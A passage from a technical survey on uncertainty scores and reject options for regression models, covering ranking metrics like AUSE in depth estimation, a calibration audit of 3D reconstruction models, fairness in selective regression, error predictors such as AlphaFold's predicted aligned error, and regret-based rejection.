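Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023) show this happening with real depth networks in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They compared one of their models with a rival called LDU on two datasets, NYU (indoor scenes) and KITTI (street scenes). On NYU, the rank correlations were almost equal (0.310 and 0.312), but their own model was less accurate and had the higher AUSE (0.153 against 0.126). On KITTI, the correlations were again close (0.678 and 0.670), but their model was more accurate and had the lower AUSE (0.235 against 0.326). Every method they tested ranked errors better on KITTI than on NYU, yet most had a higher AUSE on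 KITTI, where distances and errors are larger.

They recommend the rank correlation instead, which does allow comparisons between models of different accuracy. But it treats all positions alike, while selective risk depends mostly on the largest errors. If frames I and J swapped scores, the correlation would fall only from 0.83 to 0.82, but withholding one frame in ten would then leave an average error of 1.61 metres instead of 1.17.

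AUSE can also be low when the curve rises, meaning that the average error grows as the system withholds more predictions. In *ProvNeRF*, Nakayama, Uy and colleagues (2024) give an example from networks that reconstruct a scene from a few photographs. For one view, the rival method Bayes' Rays had an AUSE of 0.16 even though its curve rose all the way. Their own method had an AUSE of 0.30, although its curve mostly fell.

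An example with four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose their errors are 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03 metres, and the score ranks them exactly backwards. The average error rises from 1.00 to 1.03 metres as pixels are removed, but AUSE is only 0.03 because the errors are so similar that any ranking gives a curve close to the oracle's. Now suppose the errors are 1, 2, 3 and 6 metres, and the score swaps only the 2 and the 3. The average error falls from 3 metres to 1, yet AUSE is 0.125, about four times as high. AURG is slightly negative in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so papers should report both AUSE and AURG.

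Nakayama and colleagues also object that high variance does not imply a large error on any one pixel. A pixel with a typical error of 5 metres will sometimes be right by luck, and AUSE then penalises a score that was correct. Even a score that gives every pixel's typical error exactly therefore has an AUSE above zero.

### Ranking in depth maps since 2020

AUSE is a fair measure when the methods share a network and have similar accuracy, as most do in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020). The paper was the first systematic comparison of error scores for self-supervised depth networks, which learn without true distances. Such a network predicts a depth map for one image, uses it to reconstruct that image from a second image of the same scene, and learns from the mismatch between the reconstruction and the original. The second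 image can come from a stereo camera or from another moment in a video. Poggi and colleagues compared 11 ways to compute an error score for the Monodepth2 network on KITTI, removing 2% of each image's pixels at a time.

The table gives some of their results for networks trained on video, along with results for two later methods tested on the same images. Error is measured as root mean squared error in metres.

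| Error score | AUSE | AURG |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight networks | 3.98 | −0.74 |
| Difference from the depth of the mirrored image | 2.86 | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty learned from the image mismatch | 2.56 | 0.92 |
| Uncertainty learned from a first network's depth maps | 2.01 | 1.27 |
| Marsal and colleagues, 2023 | 0.33 | 2.88 |
| Hornauer and colleagues, 2025 | 0.53 | 2.83 |

Disagreement among networks, a standard choice elsewhere, did worse than random rejection here. Poggi and colleagues suspect this is because video from one camera does not fix the scale of the scene, so each network learns its own scale. When they trained on stereo pairs, where the distance between the two lenses fixes the scale, the AURG of the same method rose to 0.96. The best learned score also changed. With stereo pairs, learning the uncertainty from the image mismatch gave an AUSE of 0.94, much better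 than the 1.68 for learning it from a first network.

*MonoProb* (Marsal, Chabot and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation of the depth at each pixel. During training, it uses several depths drawn from this distribution to reconstruct the input image from another view of the scene, so the standard deviation describes the depth and not the image mismatch. A second network, trained on the first one's distributions, gets about 90% of the oracle's gain.

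They also added two measures of the score's absolute size, because AUSE only tests the order of pixels within an image. Better ranking did not always come with better calibration. For networks trained on video, the second training stage cut AUSE from 0.72 to 0.33, but the size measure based on squared errors got slightly worse, from 2.91 to 2.97. With stereo pairs, both improved.

Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, compute their score from a trained network without further training. They run the network on an image and its mirror image, and treat the squared difference between the two depth maps as a loss. The score is high at places in the image where this loss has a large gradient with respect to the network's internal features. On the same network, the gradients gave an AUSE of 0.53, compared with 2.87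 for the difference alone.

These scores have no unit, and the method rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so the worst pixel of an easy image gets the same score as the worst pixel of a hard one. The scores can be used to choose which pixels to drop, but they can't be used to decide which images to reject. Hornauer and colleagues also report a calibration error, but they rescale both the errors and the scores to between 0 and 1 before comparing them, so halving every score would not change it. They argue that finding the regions with large errors matters more than the exact unit, which is true for some uses but not for deciding when a car should brake.

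An engineer who only needs to rank errors can train a model to do that. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty whenever the gap between two pixels' scores was smaller than the gap between their errors. On KITTI, this raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.69 without making the depth estimates less accurate.

### Tests of size in 2026

Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, tested the size of the scores on 100 indoor video sequences from the ScanNet dataset, using networks trained on other indoor scenes. For each percentage q, they found the depth that should exceed the true depth q% of the time and counted how often it did. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the two percentages, was 19 percentage points for a network with a variance head and 18 for an ensemble of ten such networks. The single network did much worse than the ensemble on a separate likelihood measure,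 and both tended to be overconfident.

Their own method compares the depths that a network predicts for the same surface as the camera moves past it. If the network puts a chair 2 metres away in one frame and 2.5 in the next, after allowing for the camera's motion, at least one prediction is wrong. Adding this disagreement to the variance head's output lowered the calibration error to 13 points, using about 3% of the ensemble's energy. The method also works for networks with no uncertainty output, such as Depth Anything V2, where the calibration error was 17 points. It can't detect errors that stay the same from every viewpoint, and it assumes that nothing in the scene moves.

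Sudhakar and colleagues also warn that their measures have limits. The likelihood depends on both the accuracy of the depth predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so a more accurate network can score better even if its uncertainty estimates are no better. The calibration error can miss problems because overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in another, as it did for the squared scores.

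### An audit of seven 3D reconstruction models

The largest test of both demands is *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). These models take a set of photographs and predict, in one pass, the 3D position of the point behind each pixel and a confidence in that position. Several reconstruction programs discard all points below a fixed confidence, which makes sense only if a given confidence implies the same error everywhere. Another program, MP-SfM, converts the confidence into a standard deviation to weight the points.

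The confidence comes from the training loss. If e is the distance between the predicted and true points, C the confidence and α a positive constant, the loss for one pixel is

L = C × e − α ln C.

A high confidence multiplies the error but earns a reward through the second term. This is the same kind of bargain as in the Gaussian loss. For a single pixel, the loss is lowest when e − α ÷ C = 0, or C = α ÷ e. The network can't know e, so it gives the same confidence to all pixels that look alike to it. Because the loss is proportional to e, the best confidence for such a group is α divided by the group's average error. Turning this around gives the error that the confidence implies:

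predicted error = α ÷ C.

For example, with α = 0.2 and an average error of 0.05, the best confidence is 4, and 0.2 ÷ 4 recovers the error of 0.05. The units are relative because training first divides the positions by the points' average distance from the origin. For most of the models, training also rescales each prediction by its own average distance, so they never learn absolute size.

Deng and colleagues calculated this predicted error for seven released models on 13 datasets, using almost 28 billion pixels. Most models had two outputs, giving 168 settings in total. They checked ranking, level, slope and interval coverage. The table gives each model's medians over the datasets.

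| Model | Rank correlation within images | Level, least confident pixels | Level, most confident pixels | Slope | Interval coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.26 | 3.22 | 0.70 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.67 | 3.19 | 0.76 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.14 | 15.24 | 0.30 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 0.50 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.31 | 6.08 | 0.40 | 40% |
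| VGGT | 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.67 | 0.42 | unknown |
| StreamVGGT | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 90% |

The ranking within images was good, with a median rank correlation of 0.43. Of the 168 settings, 166 reached the pass mark, though it was only 0.10. In half of the settings, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images. When Deng and colleagues pooled the pixels of all images, only 161 settings passed. In the seven that failed, the confidence sorted the pixels within each image but was not comparable between images.

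In the median setting, the predicted error level was off by a factor of 2.4, nearly always because the actual errors were larger than predicted. For the five models trained on true positions, the predictions were overconfident in all 1,224 groups of pixels that failed the test. The problem was worst where the models were most confident. MASt3R's most confident pixels had errors 15 times as large as predicted. The median slope over all settings was 0.65, so pixels with twice the predicted error had only about 1.6 times the actual error. For the same five models, the intervals held too few of the true points at every target from 10% to 99%. At a target of 10%, no model's intervals held more than 3%.

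StreamVGGT looks like an exception only because it was trained to copy another model and the table compares it with that model. Measured against the true positions, its errors were 2.2 times as large as predicted. VGGT's levels are uncertain because its value of α isn't public.

Other designs also got the size of errors wrong, sometimes in the opposite direction. For Marigold, which draws ten depth maps and measures how much they differ, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true depths contained 17% to 41%. UniDepth v2 predicts its error directly, and the predicted errors were 3 to 34 times too large.

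### Why the models are overconfident

Longer training would not make the confidence well calibrated on unseen frames. To test whether training had stopped too early for the confidence to reach its best value, Deng and colleagues trained DUSt3R further on one of its original training datasets. The level fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates and stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 for the rest of the run. A new confidence output, trained from scratch on top of the frozen network, also became well calibrated on its training frames, but it was overconfident on frames it had not seen.

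The confidence is optimal only under the training conditions, including the scenes, the kind of true positions and the way the model rescales its output. Changing any of these makes the level less accurate. MonST3R's level was 1.38 on scenes it had trained on and 2.34 on new scenes from the same datasets, and St4RTrack's rose from 0.98 to 6.05. A variance head has a similar problem because it learns from training errors, which are smaller than errors on new data. The rescaling mattered even more for some models. CUT3R's errors were 3.0 times as large as predicted on datasets where it had learned absolute size, and 15.6 times as large on the others. Deng and colleagues scored both groups in absolute terms, which is a stricter test on the datasets where CUT3R had not learned absolute size.

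Errors in measuring the true positions explain few of the failures. Measurement noise could account for at most 12.7% of them, based on a cautious allowance by Deng and colleagues. DUSt3R was also just as overconfident on computer-generated scenes, where the true positions are known exactly.

### A repair with two constants

Since the slope and the level are both wrong, multiplying every predicted error by the same number can't be enough. Deng and colleagues use a power law:

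corrected error = e^c × (predicted error)^b

Here b is the slope of the fitted line, c is its intercept, and the first e is the number 2.718, not the error. If b is positive, a higher predicted error gives a higher corrected one, so the ranking within a dataset stays the same. For DUSt3R on KITTI, the correction multiplies a predicted error of α/10 by 2.7 and one of α/100 by 3.3, so the pixels with the highest confidence get the largest relative increase.

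They fitted the two constants on half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half. The predicted level was off by a median factor of 2.4 before the fit and 1.11 after it. The slope rose from 0.65 to 0.99, and interval coverage rose from 57% to 90.5%, against a target of 90%. A single multiplier per dataset brought the overall level almost as close, to a factor of 1.14, but errors were 0.59 times the predicted size for the least confident pixels and 1.47 times for the most confident. A separate multiplier for each of 14 confidence ranges predicted error size as well as the power law did, but it made the ranking worse because pixels on either side of a boundary could swap places.

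In ten settings, the fitted b was below 0.05, so Deng and colleagues raised it to 0.05 to protect the ranking. With b = 0.05, doubling the predicted error raises the corrected one by less than 4%, so the confidence is almost useless for predicting the size of an error. This happened with MASt3R on CO3Dv2, a dataset of everyday objects.

On a new dataset, an engineer could use the median constants from the other datasets. With those constants, the median setting was off by a factor of 1.35. MASt3R was still off by a factor of 2.22, compared with 1.18 when the constants came from a few scenes of the new dataset.

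The repair gave the right interval coverage for the dataset as a whole but not for most single scenes. Coverage came within five percentage points of the target in only a third of the held-out scenes. For example, if half the scenes in a dataset had 99% coverage and half had 81%, the average would be exactly 90%. When Deng and colleagues fitted a multiplier to each scene's own true positions, the share of scenes within five points rose to 87%, but a system in use doesn't have those positions.

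Deng and colleagues also tried four published refinements of conformal prediction and related methods, which give more weight to past frames that resemble the new one. They measured resemblance by the mix of confidence values in a frame, and none of the refinements helped. Two scenes with the same mix can have very different errors, and they could not determine whether anything visible in a scene predicts which has the larger errors. One exception is MASt3R, which predicts a scale for each frame, and dividing by that scale closed about half of the remaining gap.

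A reject option can therefore drop the least confident tenth of an image's points fairly safely. Dropping all points with a predicted error above 10 centimetres is riskier, because a predicted error of 10 centimetres could correspond to an actual error of 5 centimetres in one building and 20 in the next.

### When rejection makes a subgroup worse off

A score that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular group of inputs. The average error may then fall as the system rejects more inputs, while the error within that group rises. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found this when predicting people's annual medical costs from age, body mass index and similar features. As the system answered less often, the error rose for men but fell for women, who made up two thirds of the data. The test set had only 200 of the dataset's 1,000 people,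 so chance may explain part of this result.

Their constructed example shows the mechanism without sampling noise. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true value is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. For a majority group containing 90% of inputs, the noise has variance 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂. For the minority, the variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂), so a higher x₂ means more noise for the majority and less for the minority. For example, x₂ could be the brightness of an image, if most cars had cameras that work poorly in glare and a few had cameras that work poorly in the dark.

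If the system doesn't know which group an input belongs to, the conditional variance is a mixture of the two, 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015. It grows with x₂ because the majority dominates. Suppose the predictor outputs x₁ + x₂, which is the best prediction for both groups, and the system rejects half of the inputs. The mean squared errors are then:

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
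| Answer everything | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Reject half, using x₁ and x₂ | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| Reject half, using x₁ only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The variance rule gives the lowest possible overall error, but it leaves the minority with a higher error than no rejection would, because it keeps the inputs with low x₂, which are the noisiest for the minority. A rule that ignores x₂ lowers the error for both groups, but its overall error is higher than the variance rule's.

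Shah and colleagues propose a criterion called monotonic selective risk, which requires that tightening the threshold never raise any group's average squared error on accepted inputs. They prove that a system meets it if the predictor and the score use features given which the true value has the same mean and variance in every group. The score then equals the expected squared error within each group, so a tighter threshold removes the inputs with the highest expected error first. In the example, x₁ is such a feature and x₂ is not.

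To find such features, the method adds a penalty during training when a model fitted to one group predicts much better for that group than a model fitted to another group does. It needs group labels only during training. On the medical data, one version of the method cut the men's error, averaged over all answer rates, from 0.0175 to 0.0120, and the women's error fell too. On data about violent crime in US communities, the error for communities where at least 20% of residents are Black fell from 0.0345 to 0.0296, while the overall error rose slightly, from 0.0075 to 0.0079.

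The criterion only limits the direction in which each group's error moves. A system can meet it while rejecting one group far more often than another, or while making much larger errors for one group at every answer rate. On the crime data, errors tended to fall for both groups even without the penalty. With the penalty, the error for communities with more Black residents was still more than six times the error for the others.

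## Predicting the error directly, in whole or only its avoidable part

An error score can come from a separate model that only predicts how wrong the main model will be. The plug-in method already includes one, a second model fitted to squared errors. This approach works with any main model, even one that outputs only a number. Engineers must choose the error predictor's inputs, target and training data. Researchers disagree about whether the predictor should estimate the whole error or only the avoidable part.

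### Building an error predictor

For the distance camera, an engineer trains the distance network, freezes it, runs it on labelled frames held out from training, and records the errors. The engineer then trains a second model to predict those errors from the frames.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses this recipe because errors on the training examples would again be too small. When there is no spare data, the method holds out parts of the training set, as in cross-fitting. If the engineer splits the road frames at random, the error predictor learns from the network's errors on familiar scenes. In an image classification test, Lahlou and colleagues instead left out whole categories, so that the recorded errors included errors on unfamiliar inputs. For the camera, that would mean leaving out all foggy frames in one round and all night frames in another.

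Error predictors also differ in the information they use. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, distinguish those given only the main model's output, those also given its input, and those given a further representation of the input, such as the main model's internal features or data from another source. Using internal features takes little extra computation, but an error predictor given nothing else can miss the same unfamiliar inputs that a variance head misses, such as cars towing trailers. Lahlou and colleagues also give the error predictor an estimate of how much training data lies near the input and a measure of disagreement among models.

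The target determines what the score means. A model fitted to squared errors estimates the expected squared error, which an engineer can compare with a rejection cost in square metres, but a few large errors can dominate the fit. Among the ten invented frames, the squared errors are 64 for frame J and 16 for frame I. If the second model is trained with squared error, J accounts for about 94% of the sum of its squared targets. Using absolute errors as the target reduces this problem.

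An error predictor can also sort errors into classes and give each class a probability. Suppose it gives a frame a 70% chance of an error below 1 metre, 20% for 1 to 3 metres, 6% for 3 to 5 metres, and 4% for more than 5 metres. The chance of exceeding a 3-metre tolerance is then 10%. With typical errors of 0.5, 2, 4 and 7 metres in the four classes, the expected error is about 1.3 metres.

### Loss prediction since 2019

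Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small module to a network to predict the network's loss on each unlabelled image, so that people could label the images with the highest predicted loss next. The module reads features from several layers, reduces each set to 128 numbers, and combines them into one output. It trains alongside the main network.

Training the module with squared error failed. The main network's losses shrink as it learns, so the module mostly followed the overall decline. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained it on pairs of images. If image i has a larger true loss than image j, the penalty is

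max(0, 1 − (predicted loss of i − predicted loss of j)).

With predictions of 0.2 for i and 0.5 for j, the penalty is 1.3. It falls to zero once the prediction for i exceeds the prediction for j by at least 1.

The module ordered about 91% of pairs correctly by loss for image classification, 75% for locating people's joints in photographs, and 70% for object detection, where guessing would give 50%. On joint location, which is a regression task, the correlation between predicted and true loss was 0.68, compared with 0.45 for a score based on the spread of the network's output. The penalty trains the module only to order the losses, so its output has no unit and can't be compared with a tolerance. Lahlou and colleagues also object that the module learns only from errors on training examples.

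*Orb-v3* (2025) describes a similar confidence output for a model that predicts the forces on atoms. This output also learns from errors that shrink during training, but *Orb-v3* handles the problem differently. It sorts the force errors into classes, caps them at a size typical of a fully trained model, and prevents the confidence output from changing the main network. On datasets unlike the training data, the predicted errors still correlated well with the actual force errors.

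Inácio and colleagues handle differences in scale by predicting the percentile of a forecast's error. They repeatedly train a forecasting model on a time series up to some date, forecast the next few values and record the error, so every error is out-of-sample. They then convert each error to its percentile rank within its own series and train a model based on decision trees to predict this rank from the shape of the recent data. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the actual percentiles on the collections used for training. The correlation fell on new collections, but recovered substantially after further training on 30% of the forecast dates there. Percentiles also hide differences between series. A steady series and an erratic one both have a worst tenth, so a user can't tell from the score that the erratic series is best avoided altogether.

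Engineers can train an error predictor with the main model or afterwards. *SLURP* (2021) tests both options for a side network that takes the main network's internal features as input. More recently, Rubi and Katz trained a network to output prediction intervals together with a gate that accepts or rejects each input. When they added the gate to a frozen network, the root mean squared error at an answer rate of 50% was 5.6% higher, and worse on 15 of 18 datasets. This favours joint training, but the comparison covers one design and does not show that separate predictors trained on held-out errors do worse in general.

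### AlphaFold's predicted aligned error

The most widely used error predictor may be the one in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and AlphaFold outputs their positions. It also outputs the predicted aligned error, which is the expected error in one residue's position, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), if the predicted and true structures were lined up on another residue. According to *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures*, a public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, each with a table of these errors for all pairs of residues.

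Pairs matter because a prediction can get each part of a protein right but arrange the parts wrongly. If a protein has two rigid halves joined by a flexible link, for example, AlphaFold may get the shape of each half right but not the angle between them. The errors are then small for pairs within a half and large for pairs across the link. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that well-defined parts appear as squares of high confidence along the diagonal of the table. A biologist can use each half and ignore their arrangement, which amounts to rejecting part of the prediction.

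*CONFIDE* (2025) explains that AlphaFold uses its internal features to predict the error of each pair as probabilities over 64 classes, each 0.5 ångströms wide. The predicted error is the average over these classes, weighted by their probabilities. The last class also includes all larger errors, so AlphaFold can't distinguish an error of 35 ångströms from one of 100.

Other scores summarise the table. One of them, ipTM, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how well AlphaFold has placed two protein chains against each other. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) found that ipTM and similar scores separated good models from bad ones well, but were badly calibrated as probabilities of success. Treating ipTM as a probability overestimated the number of successful models, especially under strict quality limits. A single score can't match the success rate at every limit,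 because the same models pass a loose limit more often than a strict one. Fitting a separate rising curve from score to success rate for each limit brought the estimates close to the observed rates and kept the order of the models, apart from ties.

Poor calibration could come from the predicted errors or from the formula that summarises them. To separate these causes, *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* also calculates the scores from the true aligned errors.

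AlphaFold also predicts the local accuracy around each residue, a score called pLDDT. *CalPro* (2026) found that on artificially disturbed data, a harder test than ordinary proteins, pLDDT had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the true error, compared with 0.76 for an ensemble. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers checked both pLDDT and the ranking of candidate structures on separate data. The evidence supports using these scores to rank structures more than reading them as exact error sizes or success rates.

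### When an error predictor can beat the model's own estimate

Many models already estimate their own error, so a separate error predictor is worth training only if it does better. Gollakota and colleagues prove when one can do better for outcomes that are either 0 or 1.

Suppose a network estimates the probability p that the car ahead is braking, and y is 1 if it is and 0 if not. The loss is (y − p)². If the network's probability is right, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is the network's own estimate. The actual loss differs from this estimate by

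(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

An error predictor can improve on the network's estimate only by predicting the right-hand side. To do this, it must find inputs where y − p does not average to zero, which means the network's probabilities are miscalibrated there.

Suppose the network outputs p = 0.2 on every frame. Half the frames come from tunnels, where the car ahead brakes 30% of the time, and half from open roads, where it brakes 10% of the time. The network is calibrated overall, and its own estimate of the loss is 0.16 on every frame. The true expected loss is 0.22 in tunnels and 0.10 on open roads. An error predictor that distinguishes tunnels from open roads can therefore predict the loss with a mean squared error 0.06² = 0.0036 lower than the network's own estimate. The network could use the same distinction to improve its outputs to 0.3 in tunnels and 0.1 on open roads.

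The theorem turns this into a two-sided bound. The advantage is the reduction in mean squared error compared with the model's own estimate. The miscalibration is the largest absolute value of E[(y − p) × w(x)], where the weight w(x) picks out a group of inputs. Then

½ × largest advantage ≤ miscalibration ≤ √(largest advantage).

For squared error, the weights come from the gap between an error predictor and the model's own estimate, multiplied by 1 − 2p. The right-hand side allows a slightly wider range of error predictors, which may mix their output with the model's own estimate. In the tunnel example, the miscalibration is 0.0036, between the bounds of 0.0018 and 0.06.

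The proof requires a loss between 0 and 1 whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability, although the result extends to many other losses. The error predictor and the test for miscalibration must also use the same information. For example, a car's network that uses a camera but no radar may be well calibrated for every group that can be identified from the camera images, but miscalibrated for groups that can be identified only with radar.

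Miscalibration doesn't always help an error predictor. At p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero and the squared loss is 0.25 whether the car brakes or not, so the error predictor gains nothing from miscalibration even if the true probability is far from 0.5.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the idea on two tabular datasets about bank customers, using six kinds of model and four kinds of error predictor. The advantage grew with miscalibration and was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated.

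The theorem does not cover continuous targets such as distances. An extension allows the model to output any number, but the outcome must still be 0 or 1. The restriction matters because a binary outcome's probability p determines its variance, p(1 − p). The mean of a distance doesn't determine its variance, so a network can correctly predict a mean of 40 metres and still output a variance of 1 when the true variance is 25.

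One step of the proof does carry over, because it holds for any target between 0 and 1, including squared errors divided by some maximum. It implies that if an error predictor beats a variance head, the head's variances must be wrong on the inputs where the two differ. The predicted distances there may still be good, though. An error predictor can therefore help more in regression, especially when the network has no variance head.

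### Total error or avoidable error

The usual rule rejects an input when its total expected error is too large. Some researchers instead reject on regret, the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, the conditional variance cancels out and only the squared bias remains:

regret(x) = E[(f(x) − Y)² | X = x] − E[(m(x) − Y)² | X = x] = (f(x) − m(x))².

With a limit δ on the regret, the rule is to give f(x) if (f(x) − m(x))² ≤ δ, and withhold it otherwise.

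Two invented scenes show the difference. One is a foggy road of a kind common in the training data. The network's predictions there are only 0.5 metres too high on average, but the true distances vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The other is a car towing a trailer in clear daylight, which is rare in the training data. The image determines the distance to within about half a metre, but the network puts the trailer 3 metres too far away.

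| Scene | Irreducible error (m²) | Avoidable error (m²) | Total (m²) | Overestimates above 4.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fog | 25 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 20% |
| Rare trailer in clear daylight | 0.25 | 9 | 9.25 | 0.03% |

With a limit of 4 square metres, the total-error rule withholds both predictions, while the regret rule withholds only the trailer prediction. If the system may withhold just one, it withholds the fog prediction under the total-error rule and the trailer prediction under the regret rule.

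The last column assumes normally distributed errors and uses the 4.7-metre buffer of the braking car from earlier. The network overestimates the distance by more than this buffer on one foggy frame in five, and a perfect network would still do so on 17% of them. Irreducible error is no safer than avoidable error, because the car hits the obstacle either way. The regret rule accepts the prediction in fog, which is the more dangerous one. The trailer would be more dangerous if the network overestimated its distance by 6 metres, because nearly every such overestimate would exceed the buffer.

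Which rule is right depends on what happens after a rejection. If the car slows down at a fixed cost c, comparing c with the total error gives the lowest cost. Suppose instead that the system passes the frame to an ideal expert who sees only the same image and charges δ. The expert's error in fog is still 25 square metres, so rejection costs 25 + δ. In general it costs σ²(x) + δ, and the conditional variance appears on both sides of the comparison:

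(f(x) − m(x))² + σ²(x) ≤ σ²(x) + δ.

The regret rule suits a system that can use a better model with the same inputs, while the total-error rule suits one that can slow down or read another sensor.

Engineers can also use regret to find where the network's predictions could improve, but regret alone does not determine which new data to collect, because some inputs are rare. If trailers appear in one frame in a million, better trailer predictions barely lower the average error.

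### Estimating the avoidable error

The regret rule needs the distance between f(x) and m(x), but nobody knows m(x), and a single observed error doesn't reveal it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener replace m with the best model in the same class as f, for example the best linear model. They consider every model in the class that fits the training data nearly as well as the fitted one. The system accepts the fitted model's prediction at x if all of these models predict nearly the same value there. Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every accepted prediction lies within a chosen distance ε of the best model's prediction. Under certain conditions, the answer rate approaches 100% as the training set grows.

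Checking every model would be impossible, but two refits are enough. Suppose the fitted model predicts 40 metres at x, and ε is 3. The engineer refits the model twice, forcing it to predict 43 metres at x and then 37. If either refit raises the average squared training error only from 4 to 4.1, the data hardly constrain the prediction at x, and the system rejects x. If both refits raise the error to 9, a prediction 3 metres higher or lower would contradict the data, and the system accepts x. The cut-off for the rise in error depends on the size of the training set and the flexibility of the model class.

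For linear regression, a formula gives the bound without any refits. The bound grows as x moves away from most of the training inputs, but it does not depend on how noisy the outcomes are near x. It would therefore be small in fog if the training data included many similar foggy cases, even if their outcomes were noisy.

The best model in a class can still make large errors. In the earlier example, the model could output only one number for all frames, and the best choice was 36 metres. With enough data, the rule would accept every prediction, although each one is 16 or 24 metres off.

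*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* uses Bayesian statistics instead. It starts from assumptions about which models are plausible, then weights each model by how well it fits the training data. For squared error, the expected regret at x is the variance of these models' mean predictions, and the paper proves that rejecting inputs where this variance exceeds a threshold is optimal under its assumptions. Disagreement within an ensemble approximates this variance.

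The paper tests the rule on simulated cubic curves with known noise, over 3,000 trials for each setting. Scoring by regret gave the lowest average regret at every training size. With few examples, scoring by total error did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was avoidable. With more data, noise made up most of the total, and the gap between the two rules widened. The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so it doesn't show what happens when the true curve lies outside the model class.

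Lahlou and colleagues developed DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction) partly for that case. It subtracts an estimate of the irreducible error from the error predictor's estimate of the total error. Held-out errors include mistakes shared by all the networks in an ensemble, which disagreement between the networks misses.

Avoidable error is hard to estimate because it requires subtracting the irreducible error from the total. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate the irreducible error from the spread of repeated results. Three results of 38, 40 and 45 have a sample variance of 13. This isn't possible on a road, where a camera never records the same image with a new true distance. When the irreducible error is large, small relative errors in either estimate can also cause a large relative error in the difference. In fog, estimates of 27 for the total and 24 for the irreducible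 error give an avoidable error of 3 instead of 0.25.

When no noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero, so their score estimates the total error. They did this in their main regression test on real data, where the task was to predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. Their score correlated better with the actual errors than the scores from several other methods did, and it captured the size of the errors, which ensembles underestimated. This result supports learning to predict errors from held-out data, but it isn't evidence that separating out the avoidable part helps.

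### Testing scores against the true regret

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measure regret on data where several people labelled each input, and use the spread of the labels as a proxy for the irreducible error. The dataset closest to regression contains photographs of faces, each with many people's guesses of the person's age.

They also prove that the two rules are ends of one scale. If a system has to limit both its selective risk and its average regret, the best score is

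(1 − λ) × irreducible error + λ × avoidable error,

with λ between ½ and 1. At ½, the score ranks inputs by total error, and at 1 by regret. For the invented scenes, the fog has the higher score until λ reaches about 0.74, and the trailer after that.

In a simulated regression problem, three ways of scoring inputs each rejected a different 20% of them. Scoring by total error rejected the noisy region, scoring by regret rejected the places where the predictor was wrong, and detecting unfamiliar inputs rejected the region with little training data. Flagging unfamiliar inputs is therefore an imperfect substitute for scoring by regret, because a model can be right where data are sparse and wrong where they are plentiful.

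On the age data, the fourteen tested methods ranked similarly by total error and by regret, with a correlation of 0.92, although only about 35% of the total error was avoidable. The ranking by regret was stable between training runs on five of eight image classification datasets. The median correlation on those five was 0.81, but one had a correlation of only 0.25.

Using true regret to select new images for labeling beat random selection by 2.8% to 7.5% on the age data. On the classification datasets, it mostly performed about the same as random selection or worse.

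Keeping separate estimates of the two kinds of error hardly helped. On two classification datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its better single estimate. Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, so these figures are optimistic.

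## Quantiles and prediction intervals

An error predictor or a variance head estimates how large an error is likely to be, but not whether the prediction is more likely to be too high or too low. The direction matters for the braking car because only overestimates of the distance make it crash. Quantiles can show this. For a given frame, the true distance falls below the 5% quantile 5% of the time and below the 95% quantile 95% of the time. The range between these two quantiles is a 90% prediction interval.

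### The pinball loss

A network trained with squared error learns the mean. To make it learn a quantile, engineers change the loss. For a quantile level p, an output q and a true value y, the pinball loss is

p × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) otherwise.

With p = 0.05, each metre by which the output exceeds the true distance adds 0.95 to the loss, and each metre by which it falls short adds 0.05. The network therefore minimises its average loss by giving a low output that the true distance rarely falls below.

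A small change to q shows why the best output is exactly the quantile. Suppose a share F of the true distances behind a frame lie below q. Raising q by a tiny step δ adds (1 − p)δ to the loss for those distances and takes pδ off the loss for the others. The average loss changes by

(1 − p)Fδ − p(1 − F)δ = (F − p)δ.

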